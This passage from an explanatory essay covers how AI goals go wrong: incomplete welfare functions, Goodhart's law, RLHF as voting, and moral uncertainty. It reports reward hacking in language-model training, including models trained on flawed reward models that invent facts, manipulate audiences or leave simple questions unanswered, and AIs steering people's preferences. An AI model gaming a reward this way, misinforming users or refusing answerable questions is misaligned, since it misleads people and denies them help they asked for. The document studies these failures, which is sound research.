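This is reassuring only if the formula is accurate everywhere, including in situations nobody has seen. A formula that leaves out medicine is wrong by an unlimited amount where medicine runs out, and that is where the AI ends up. The formula with a weight of 0.6 is also wrong by an unlimited amount there, but the AI following it has no reason to go near that point.

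### Optimising an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an AI's goal is bound to do harm. In their model, human welfare rises with each of several features of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. The AI keeps changing the world to raise its score as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest level, because otherwise the AI could have reduced it further to raise the score.

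Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so each one gets harder to raise the higher it already is. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal.

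Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero. Welfare starts at 16. As the AI shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, welfare rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the AI's score is still rising, so it keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Welfare is then 14.1, lower than it was at the start.

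Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete goal eventually pushes welfare below any given level if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough for this, as long as each feature adds to welfare and uses up resources independently of the others, and its cost per unit never falls towards zero.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example none can go below zero, which is why welfare stops falling at 14.1.

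The first condition fails when one good can fully replace another, as in the *θ* = 0 column of the table. It holds for logarithmic welfare and for the higher curvatures that most economists prefer. Those curvatures make a planner cautious about extinction but also make omissions more dangerous.

The paper's reviewers were positive but had some doubts. According to the summary published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, they questioned how far the results apply to real systems and found the conditions hard to interpret. One reviewer summarised the theorem as saying, roughly, that the AI can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The theorem is more useful than this almost obvious statement suggests, because it shows that the AI heads for the bad region, rather than just risking wandering into it, whichever features the designers include.

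### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to this set-up prevent the harm. If the AI keeps every omitted feature as it is and values the other features correctly, then every rise in its score is a real gain, but the gain may be small. In the numerical example, diversity and well-being already use up 98 of the 100 units, so an AI that had to keep them unchanged couldn't improve anything.

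Letting people revise the goal at regular intervals does not by itself guarantee a good outcome. In the worst case, the AI destroys a great deal of a feature the goal omits, for a trivial gain in its score, before anyone can react. In that case, the only safe policy is to switch the AI off immediately.

The result is better if the AI never wastes resources, so that whatever it takes from omitted features goes into the features it is supposed to improve. People can then list the features whose improvement adds the most welfare per unit of resources, and change the list before it goes out of date. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right features to list at the start, and the designers should stop the AI when all four features reach 5.

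Combining the two ideas gives the strongest result. At each step, people tell the AI to trade only between the feature that currently matters most per unit of resources and the one that matters least, and to hold the rest fixed. This process leads to the best possible state.

These remedies require much less knowledge than specifying a complete welfare function would, because people only have to judge what matters most at the moment. But the AI must change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must not interfere when they revise its goal. Holding omitted features fixed is also hard when nobody has a list of them.

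### Too narrow and too wide

Two of Growiec and Prettner's routes to extinction come from this line of work. In the "too narrow" case, human consumption has two parts, $C = C_1 + C_2$, but the AI maximises welfare from $C_1$ alone. Since $C_2$ uses up resources and adds nothing to the AI's score, the AI cuts it to the minimum. Everyone dies if $C_2$ is something like fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature.

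This may not happen straight away, because the AI might need a technology that doesn't exist yet to produce $C_1$ without $C_2$. For example, as long as food can only be grown in open fields, an AI that maximises food also has to keep the air fit for plants. People would be safe until the AI invented a way to grow food without such air, and the years of good results before then would give them no evidence about the danger.

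In the "too wide" case, the AI counts something that kills people as consumption, so it produces that too. Besides the blissful drug, Growiec and Prettner mention a deadly virus and bacteria that help turn plants into energy but are lethal to humans. This is also an omission in a sense, because the AI's goal leaves out the harm the extra product does.

Both cases require more than a slight error about consumption. If welfare depended on the sum $C_1 + C_2$, more of $C_1$ could make up for the loss of $C_2$, and nobody would need to die. The deaths come from assuming that people can't live without $C_2$, which the sum doesn't express. The AI's goal in both cases also lacks the survival probability *M(t)* used in the original planning problem. An AI that counted welfare as zero after extinction, and predicted extinction correctly, would give up a great deal of $C_1$ to keep people alive. But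 it might keep them only barely alive, and its designers would have to define "alive" to exclude frozen bodies.

The goal can also leave out a danger. Growiec and Prettner consider a world in which the risk of extinction rises with consumption, for instance through pollution or more powerful weapons, and spending on safety reduces that risk. If the AI's goal became fixed before anyone discovered this link, the AI might spend nothing on safety, and extinction would then be certain in the long run.

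### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Exam results, for example, are a reasonable guide to how much pupils have learned until a school bases teachers' pay on them. Growiec and Prettner list Goodhart's law as one of six reasons why alignment is hard.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes the mechanism clear. A model can give three answers, and a reward that mixes true quality with something irrelevant scores them as follows:

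| | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sensible because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Suppose we keep this reward fixed, but let the model write several drafts and select the one with the highest reward. Average quality is 0.74 with one draft and rises to 0.84 with four, mainly because the model avoids Answer 2. With a hundred drafts it falls to 0.47, because Answer 3 usually appears at least once and always gets the highest reward.

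Further optimisation doesn't always do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If huge errors are rare compared with huge real successes, the highest-scoring options are still mostly good, but if huge errors are more common, the highest-scoring options are mostly errors.

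*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that it matters where the errors occur. In one of its cases, the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, so maximising the measure drives the real goal towards zero. An incomplete welfare function has this problem whenever the AI can raise its score by using up something the function omits.

### What happens in AI training

Goodhart's law applies when developers train a language model to maximise a score. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues studied this with reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used a larger reward model to measure true quality. As training raised the predicted score, true quality first improved and then got worse.

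*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions of a different kind from those used in training, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent after 240 steps and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

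In other experiments, quality levelled off. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model earned its reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true score stayed close to zero.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two small language models against two reward models and used two larger reward models to measure true quality. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in true quality. True quality stopped rising but hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a standard penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, which in effect limits how hard the model can optimise.

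The two reward models each matched the true ranking in about 80 per cent of comparisons, but they led to opposite behaviour. Neither could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained on it invented details about non-existent laws, novels and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before this training. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and the models trained on it left 67 to 98 per cent of simple factual questions unanswered, compared with 10 to 21 per cent before. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A reward model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how its remaining errors will affect an AI trained on it.

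Greater accuracy did help. In a separate test, the language models wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. When the reward models had learned from 5,000 comparisons, 42 per cent of the gain in reward did not reflect a gain in true quality. With 80,000 comparisons, this fell to 17 per cent.

A proxy can also be something that a business wants. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win sales, votes or engagement from a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model. Problems such as false product claims and disinformation became more common in the models' messages in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Most of the rates were low. For instance, one model's rate of false product claims rose from 0.9 to at most 1.4 per cent. On social media, one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 to as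 much as 4.8 per cent, while the other's fell. The audience's approval was a fair proxy for how persuasive a message was, but it didn't account for whether the message was true.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares wrong weights with other errors, using AI agents given nine faulty goals in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, a video game and diabetes treatment. Four of the goals had the right components with the wrong weights, and by the paper's count only one of these lowered the true score. The other five measured the wrong thing, covered only part of the system or left something out, and four of those lowered it. The sample is small, and the count slightly understates the danger of wrong weights, because in one of the three wrong-weight cases counted as harmless, the true score eventually fell with longer training.

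Several of the failures appeared suddenly. When the goal was high average speed instead of short journeys, smaller models merged cars smoothly onto a motorway. Larger models stopped the cars on the slip road from merging at all, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. A designer could not have predicted this from the smaller models' behaviour.

Developers can sometimes fix an omission from a reward function once they notice it. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a model designed to respond while its user is still speaking stopped anticipating requests because its reward gave no credit for anticipating them. Rewarding anticipation and retraining the model fixed the problem.

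These experiments measure different things, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of this research, warns against fitting a single law to them. None tested a formula for human welfare, and most used small models on a narrow task. But they show that optimising an imperfect score often goes wrong in practice, and they suggest that the usual result in language models is less dramatic than in the theorem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these models rarely fail completely and more often learn to look good to whoever is judging them.

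### Does the goal have to be exact?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If an AI had all our values except boredom, for example, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect experience. Growiec and Prettner similarly write that there is only one way to get the AI's goal right and many ways to get it wrong.

That claim is too strong for weights. In the example with food and medicine, people lose 2 per cent or less at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. An error in inequality aversion can also do little harm. Among the three policies for Ana and Ben, a planner who uses a curvature of 2 when the right value is 1 picks policy B instead of C, a loss equivalent to 1.5 per cent of consumption.

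Fast growth makes errors of this size look even smaller. If an AI with a weight of 0.9 on food makes the economy a thousand times larger, people are as well off as they would be in a correctly run economy 600 times larger than today's, and most would be very happy with that.

Growth may also make up for a partial omission, but this depends heavily on curvature. Suppose the AI in the thousandfold economy puts nearly everything into food, while some medicine survives as a by-product. With logarithmic welfare, people are better off than today unless medicine falls below a two-thousandth of its current level. At *θ* = 2, they are worse off once medicine falls by slightly less than half, and no amount of food can compensate for losing more than half of it.

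A roughly right function could leave people far better off if it is curved and includes everything important. But it is hard to know whether anything is missing. People tend to discover that something matters when they start to lose it, as they did with the ozone layer, and a powerful AI could use up things that have never been scarce. Adding human survival as a separate term would protect against the worst omissions if the AI understood the term correctly, but it would not guarantee that people's lives were worth living.

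In an online comment, Growiec accepts that intelligent systems may well converge on human values, because those values include a desire for power and control. But he considers an AI that cares selflessly about humanity's flourishing for ever a small and fragile target. He may be right, but this is mainly a worry about whether an AI will care about people at all. An AI that did care could get many of the details wrong without causing a disaster.

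On the aggregation rule itself, Growiec and Prettner conclude only that bad outcomes for many people remain plausible. The first example shows how this could happen if *x* is Ana's consumption and *y* is Ben's. With a weight of 0.9 on Ana, society loses 40 per cent, but Ben gets 80 per cent less than he should. In an economy a thousand times larger, he would still have 200 times as much as he has now, so he would be treated very unfairly but would not be in danger. But if the AI's list of people leaves Ben out, he gets nothing however large the economy becomes.

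Their conclusion therefore seems about right for a wrong degree of inequality aversion, but it may understate the harm from some other errors. A formula that depends only on total consumption ignores who gets it, and one that maximises average welfare at each moment ignores how many people there are. Either formula would look like a small change, but a strong enough optimiser could reduce the human population to almost zero by maximising it.

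## Can an AI learn the welfare function from people?

People who write a welfare function by hand will probably leave something out. An AI might do better by learning the function from what people do, how they rate its answers, and what they tell researchers about fair shares. It could learn a great deal about individuals this way, but it would still need assumptions about which choices are mistakes, how strongly people feel, and what to do when they disagree.

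### Learning from what people do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error how to get a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a record of someone's choices and looks for the reward function that those choices serve best. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have long done nearly the same thing under the name "dynamic discrete choice".

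The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^v$, where *v* is its value to the person. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings and the coast road on the rest. On this model, the motorway is worth one unit more to her than the coast road, because $e/(e+1)$ is about 0.73. With enough choices like this, an AI can estimate how she weighs travel time against tolls and scenery.

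The method can work very well for a narrow task. Researchers estimated people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the method's largest published use. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

However, many reward functions fit the same choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, lists several reasons. If we double every reward and assume that a commuter's choices are twice as noisy, the predictions stay the same. Giving her five points for entering a town and taking them away when she leaves also doesn't change her best route.

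These differences don't matter for predicting one person's journeys. But doubling the values matters when a planner adds up different people's welfare, because the method measures each person's values relative to the noise in that person's own choices. Suppose Ana and Ben care equally about a short journey, but Ben chooses his route half asleep. His choices will look more random, so an AI that assumes equal noise will conclude that he cares less than Ana.

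Leaving out facts about a person's situation can cause worse errors. The commuter may avoid the motorway because she can't afford the toll, or because she hasn't heard that it has opened. An AI that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes the coast road. Similarly, an AI that learned from poor people's choices while ignoring their budgets might infer that they like crowded flats.

More varied evidence removes some of the ambiguity. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved that an AI can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by observing the same noisily rational person in sufficiently different environments. Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who may not yet know what she likes, such as a newcomer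 who eats at a different restaurant every week.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how people's behaviour relates to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour *π*:

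$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. The AI observes only *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann give the AI the best possible chance by assuming that it knows what the person would do in every situation.

A man who smokes every day may enjoy smoking and have good reasons to continue. He may want to be healthy but give in to cravings. Or he may hate smoking and be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into the man's behaviour.

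Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and some absurd explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the simplest possible. One is that he has no goals and just behaves as he does, and another is that whatever he does is exactly what he wants.

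A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is also easy to reverse. A programmer can put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner, so that the person is modelled as trying to get as little reward as possible. The program is hardly any longer, and it predicts the same behaviour. So an AI that prefers short explanations can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite.

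Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but we can rule out the worst result, the reversed explanation, with the weak assumption that people rarely try to make their own lives as bad as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann think people already share many such assumptions, which is why we often agree about each other's mistakes. They hope an AI given a small set of these assumptions could infer the rest from data.

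Language models have probably learned many of these assumptions from what people write about regret and temptation. This doesn't strictly get around the theorem, because writing "I wish I could stop smoking" is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that the writer means it. But almost everyone would accept that assumption.

The serious difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If the smoker is giving in to cravings, an AI meant to raise his welfare should perhaps make cigarettes harder to get. If he has thought about the risks and prefers to smoke, it should leave him alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. An AI that adopted one group's assumptions might misjudge the other group's welfare, and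 observing people for longer wouldn't correct the error.

### Feedback training as an election

Developers of language models rely more on people's ratings than on their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater typically sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that the formula

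$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

matches the raters' choices as closely as possible.

This is the formula for the noisy commuter, applied to many people as if they were one. If three raters prefer A and two prefer B, the formula treats them as a single indecisive rater. That may be reasonable when the raters are checking a sum, but not when they disagree about euthanasia.

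Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters really disagree, a reward model with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates. The mathematics is much older than language models, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in a 2024 paper.

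A Borda count can pass over the answer that most people prefer. Suppose five raters rank three answers as follows:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If every rater compares every pair, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. B therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. When we fit the formula to these comparisons, it predicts that raters will choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 40 per cent of the time.

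B may still be the better answer. If the majority find B almost as good as A, and the other two can't stand A, B is a sensible compromise. But if the majority like A far more than B, and the other two barely mind A, A is better. The rankings are identical, so the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda counts favour broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

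The result also depends on which other answers are in the data. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Adding C puts B ahead, even if C is only a slightly worse paraphrase of B. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone then has to decide how similar answers must be to count.

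Even cleaning the data can change the winner. Many developers replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. They may think they are removing noise, but this replaces the Borda count with a different voting rule. In the example, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it would now come first.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting rules pick three different winners from the same rankings. Arrow's theorem means no rule based only on rankings is free of such problems, but a developer can at least choose the rule deliberately.

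### What pairwise ratings leave out

Comparisons contain little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 60 per cent of the time. Everyone might prefer A slightly, by 0.4 units of welfare, which leads each person to choose it 60 per cent of the time. Or four-fifths of people might prefer A by 1.1 units while one-fifth prefer B by 6.9. The formula predicts the same 60 per cent in the second case, but A is worse than B by an average of 0.5 units per person.

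Planners who care about equality face a similar problem. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a welfare of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. An egalitarian planner prefers the first. But if each rater makes only one comparison, a group evenly divided between strong opposing views produces the same data as a group in which nobody cares.

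Asking each person for two comparisons can be enough to solve this, under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. The planner can then estimate how many people hold each set of preferences, and apply any social welfare function to the result. The time people take to answer may help too, as it does with happiness surveys. Collecting richer data about each rater therefore seems more useful than collecting more single comparisons.

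A different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, can also limit the damage. It looks for a model whose answers do at least as well as any rival model's when raters compare them, without giving answers scores. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the model varies its answers instead of settling on one. When raters are very consistent, the largest factor by which the welfare it produces can fall short of the best possible is at most about half that for RLHF. No method that gets one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller factor.

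Consistent raters are a problem for the standard formula, which estimates how close two answers are from how often people change their minds about which is better. If people never change their minds, the formula can recover only which answer they prefer.

A trained reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. This can't happen if each answer has its own score, but real reward models calculate scores from features of the answers, so changing one score affects others. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that comparisons between very different answers, or comparisons of a very common kind, can outweigh the others in training. The model may then rank two nearly identical answers in the opposite order from the one all raters chose.

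Hollender and Kraiczy prove that somewhat more flexible reward models, including small neural networks, can fail in the same way. They built their examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how often it happens in real systems. They also show that the problem disappears for simple reward models under idealised conditions, when the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions. Choosing the training data carefully might therefore help.

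### Decisions that affect other people

Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by giving each user a personalised model. That makes sense for the tone of an answer, but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) developed a method for shared decisions. They describe each option by a list of features and estimate how much weight each person puts on each feature. They summarise an AI's decisions by how much of each feature the AI delivers, compared with choosing at random. To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply these amounts by that person's weights and add up the results.

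Suppose an AI chooses between kidney patients. Compared with a coin toss, the patients it picks gain 2 more years of life on average but have waited half a year less. Ana puts a weight of 1 on each year of life and 1 on each year of waiting, so her welfare is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Ben gives waiting the same weight but puts only 0.1 on each year of life, so his welfare is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and by his standards the AI does worse than a coin toss. Because each person's welfare is a weighted sum, a designer can look for decisions that maximise total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a chosen floor.

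Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to people's choices about kidney patients, charitable food deliveries, language model answers and trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups. The language model data came from 2,387 people. Some of them did worse than they would have with random choices, whether the AI maximised total welfare or was trained by RLHF. Adding a floor protected them but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that loss came from accommodating a small number of people with unusual preferences.

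They also prove that, in their model, RLHF has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. The Borda count determines which answer gets the highest score. The random-rater result applies to an AI that picks between two answers with the probabilities their scores imply, rather than always choosing the higher-scoring one.

When a randomly chosen person decides, nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But this method can lose a lot of welfare, because a mild preference shared by many people often overrides a strong preference held by a few. Total welfare fell short of the highest possible by 16 per cent for kidneys, 26 per cent for language model answers, 31 per cent for food deliveries and 42 per cent for trolley problems. The losses were smaller where people agreed more.

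These percentages depend on how well the method measures people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their estimates on choices they had held back. The estimates predicted 88 per cent of the kidney choices but only 60 per cent of the trolley choices, where guessing would get half right. Respondents in the kidney study also gave a different answer 7 per cent of the time when they saw the same question again.

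The problem of the half-asleep commuter also arises here. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the standard formula to estimate each person's weights from that person's choices, so people who choose more consistently appear to have stronger preferences. Unless a designer rescales the weights, those people count for more in total welfare.

### From ratings to a whole society

The kidney and food studies come closer to questions of distribution than ratings of chatbot answers do, because a rater who prefers one explanation of inheritance tax to another may simply find it clearer. But even in the kidney study, people chose only which of two patients should get one organ. An AI can't learn from those choices how to share an economy's consumption among billions of people, how many people there should be, or how much extinction risk is acceptable. An AI that answered those questions by extrapolating from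 ratings would rely mostly on whatever assumptions its training had built into the reward model.

The raters may also differ from the people the AI will affect. Developers have often recruited raters through online work platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative panel, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives. They add that small children and animals might need someone to speak for them.

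### Asking people for a rule

Developers can ask people about rules directly instead of inferring a rule from ratings. Some already train models on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. The researchers who introduced this method said they wrote their list "in a fairly ad-hoc way" (quoted in Conitzer et al.). A more systematic procedure could draw on experiments and surveys about fairness.

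In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five experiments of this kind, with 2,508 participants. In one version, players harvested wood in separate fields with many or few trees, and an AI assistant could help them. Participants chose between an assistant that maximised the group's total harvest and one that gave priority to the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they would get, while others chose without knowing, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance.

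Participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off players more often than those who knew their position. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics explained the difference well. Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons, and were more likely to stick to their choice after learning which field they had.

This is good evidence that people choose differently when they can't favour themselves. It is weaker evidence for Rawls's rule, because a planner who adds up welfare might also help the worst-off players. Suppose the assistant can raise one player's harvest from 100 logs to 130, or another's from 20 to 35. The first choice produces more wood, but with logarithmic utility the second adds about twice as much welfare. The participants could have rejected maximising wood without rejecting maximising welfare.

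Surveys can estimate inequality aversion more precisely, for example by asking how much waste people would accept when the government moves money from rich to poor. Suppose the government takes a dollar from someone on $100,000 and gives what is left to someone on $10,000. A person who accepts losing at most 50 cents has an inequality aversion parameter *μ* of 0.7. If her limit is 90 cents, *μ* is 0, and if it is 99 cents, *μ* is −1. Few people have a firm opinion on whether 90 or 99 cents is too much to lose, yet the difference would greatly change what an AI does.

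People's views also may not fit a formula with a single parameter. Ingvild Almås and colleagues ran an experiment on inequality with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. They found that the source of an inequality, which no value of *μ* can represent, mattered much more to people than the cost of reducing it. Attitudes also varied a great deal between countries.

### Does a majority make a rule right?

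If most people agreed on a value of *μ*, an AI would have some reason to use it. When many people think about a question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is usually right. Conitzer and colleagues mention this argument for questions of fact. The argument is less convincing for questions of distribution, because people often have something to gain from the answer and may share prejudices. For example, majorities have supported slavery and opposed votes for women.

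Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Similarly, a perfect survey would show which rule people favour, but a designer would still have to assume that the AI should follow it. When people favour different rules, the designer also has to choose how to count their votes.

A better argument for following the majority is that people are more likely to accept decisions they had a say in. An AI that imposed an unpopular rule, even a correct one, would take away people's control over how their society works. These are good reasons to consult people, but they don't show that the rule the majority chooses is the true welfare function. Following the majority also doesn't protect minorities unless the designers add a safeguard, such as a guaranteed minimum level of welfare.

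### Preferences an AI can change

Learning from people becomes harder if the AI can influence what they want. Suppose an AI scores a woman's welfare by the share of her wishes that have come true, which is currently 4 out of 10. It could fulfil two more, which would raise her score to 60 per cent. Or it could persuade her to give up all six unfulfilled wishes, which would raise her score to 100 per cent and might be much easier.

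One solution is to use only the preferences people have today. But people often have good reasons to change their minds, and an AI that held everyone to their present wishes could serve goals that nobody has any more. If it uses people's later preferences instead, it has a reason to steer people toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. It could also try to work out what people would have wanted without its influence, but that is hard when it affects almost everything they read and do.

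In a 2024 paper, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each one either allowed the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. The researchers concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by the standard of their own goals. This helps distinguish manipulation from education. A teacher changes what her pupils want, but she usually leaves them better able to pursue it. To apply the test, however, the AI has to know people's goals and recognise their mistakes, and it can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

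### The values language models already express

Language models already make choices about people's welfare when researchers ask them to. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed it to do this.

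These measurements have the same weaknesses as measurements of people. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't rate them as equal, and researchers need a formula to turn its choices into amounts of value. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested similar surveys of models' cultural values. The results changed a great deal with how the questions were presented, and a model's views on some issues did not reliably predict its views on others. A model's answers to hypothetical questions may also be a poor guide to what it does when it controls a budget.

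Treating the figures for GPT-4o as a stable welfare function would therefore be a mistake. But unstable values can still do harm, because developers use language models as judges. When they train a model on a written constitution, another model typically judges which answers fit the principles better. If the judging model's choices give less weight to some people's lives than to others', even if only when a question is worded in a certain way, training can pass that bias on to the new model without anyone choosing it.

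## What can be done while the welfare function stays unknown?

Designers who can't write down the right welfare function, or learn it from people, still have to decide how an AI should act. The AI could weigh several candidate functions, avoid plans that look terrible under any of them, or leave some comparisons undecided. Its designers could also let people correct its goal later, or give it no welfare function.

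### Averaging over candidates

Philosophers call doubt about which moral view is right "moral uncertainty". One common response is to treat it like doubt about facts, such as whether it will rain. An AI using this method gives each candidate welfare function a probability, scores every plan under each candidate, and picks the plan with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities.

Averaging helps most when some of the candidate functions leave something out. In the example with food and medicine, an AI whose function omits medicine buys none, and people lose everything. If the AI instead gives that function and the correct one each a probability of 50 per cent, it spends a quarter of its resources on medicine, and the loss is equivalent to 13 per cent of consumption. Even if the correct function has a probability of only 10 per cent, the loss is 56 per cent.

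This calculation assumes that a unit of welfare is the same amount under both functions. In general, candidate welfare functions have no common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose policy A gives Ana $10,000 a year and Ben $90,000, policy B gives them $40,000 each, and policy C gives Ana $30,000 and Ben $55,000. The designers want to add up Ana's and Ben's utilities, and they think the curvature of utility (*θ*) is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. At *θ* = 0, only total consumption matters.

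If the AI measures consumption in thousands of dollars, applies the standard formula and averages the three totals, A comes first with 35.6, ahead of C with 30.8 and B with 29.1. If it measures consumption in millions of dollars, B comes first. Each candidate still ranks the policies as before, but the new unit makes differences at *θ* = 2 much larger relative to differences at *θ* = 0. The designers could avoid this by converting every score into Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, the amount per person that would be just as good if everyone had it. C then comes first. Money is a sensible scale, but the candidates don't require it.

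An unlikely candidate can also dominate the average if it assigns enough welfare to some outcome. In the earlier calculation, permanent growth of 30 per cent a year made total welfare infinite at *θ* = 0.7. An AI that gave this curvature a probability of 1 per cent would also calculate an infinite average welfare. It would then accept any extinction risk short of certainty, despite being 99 per cent confident in curvatures that strictly limit the acceptable risk.

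Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a "moral parliament" to prevent such takeovers. Each candidate gets delegates in proportion to its probability, so a candidate with infinite stakes gets no extra seats. The delegates then bargain and vote. Suppose *θ* = 0 has 40 of 100 seats, *θ* = 1 has 35 and *θ* = 2 has 25. C beats A by 60 votes to 40 and beats B by 75 to 25, although the largest group likes A best.

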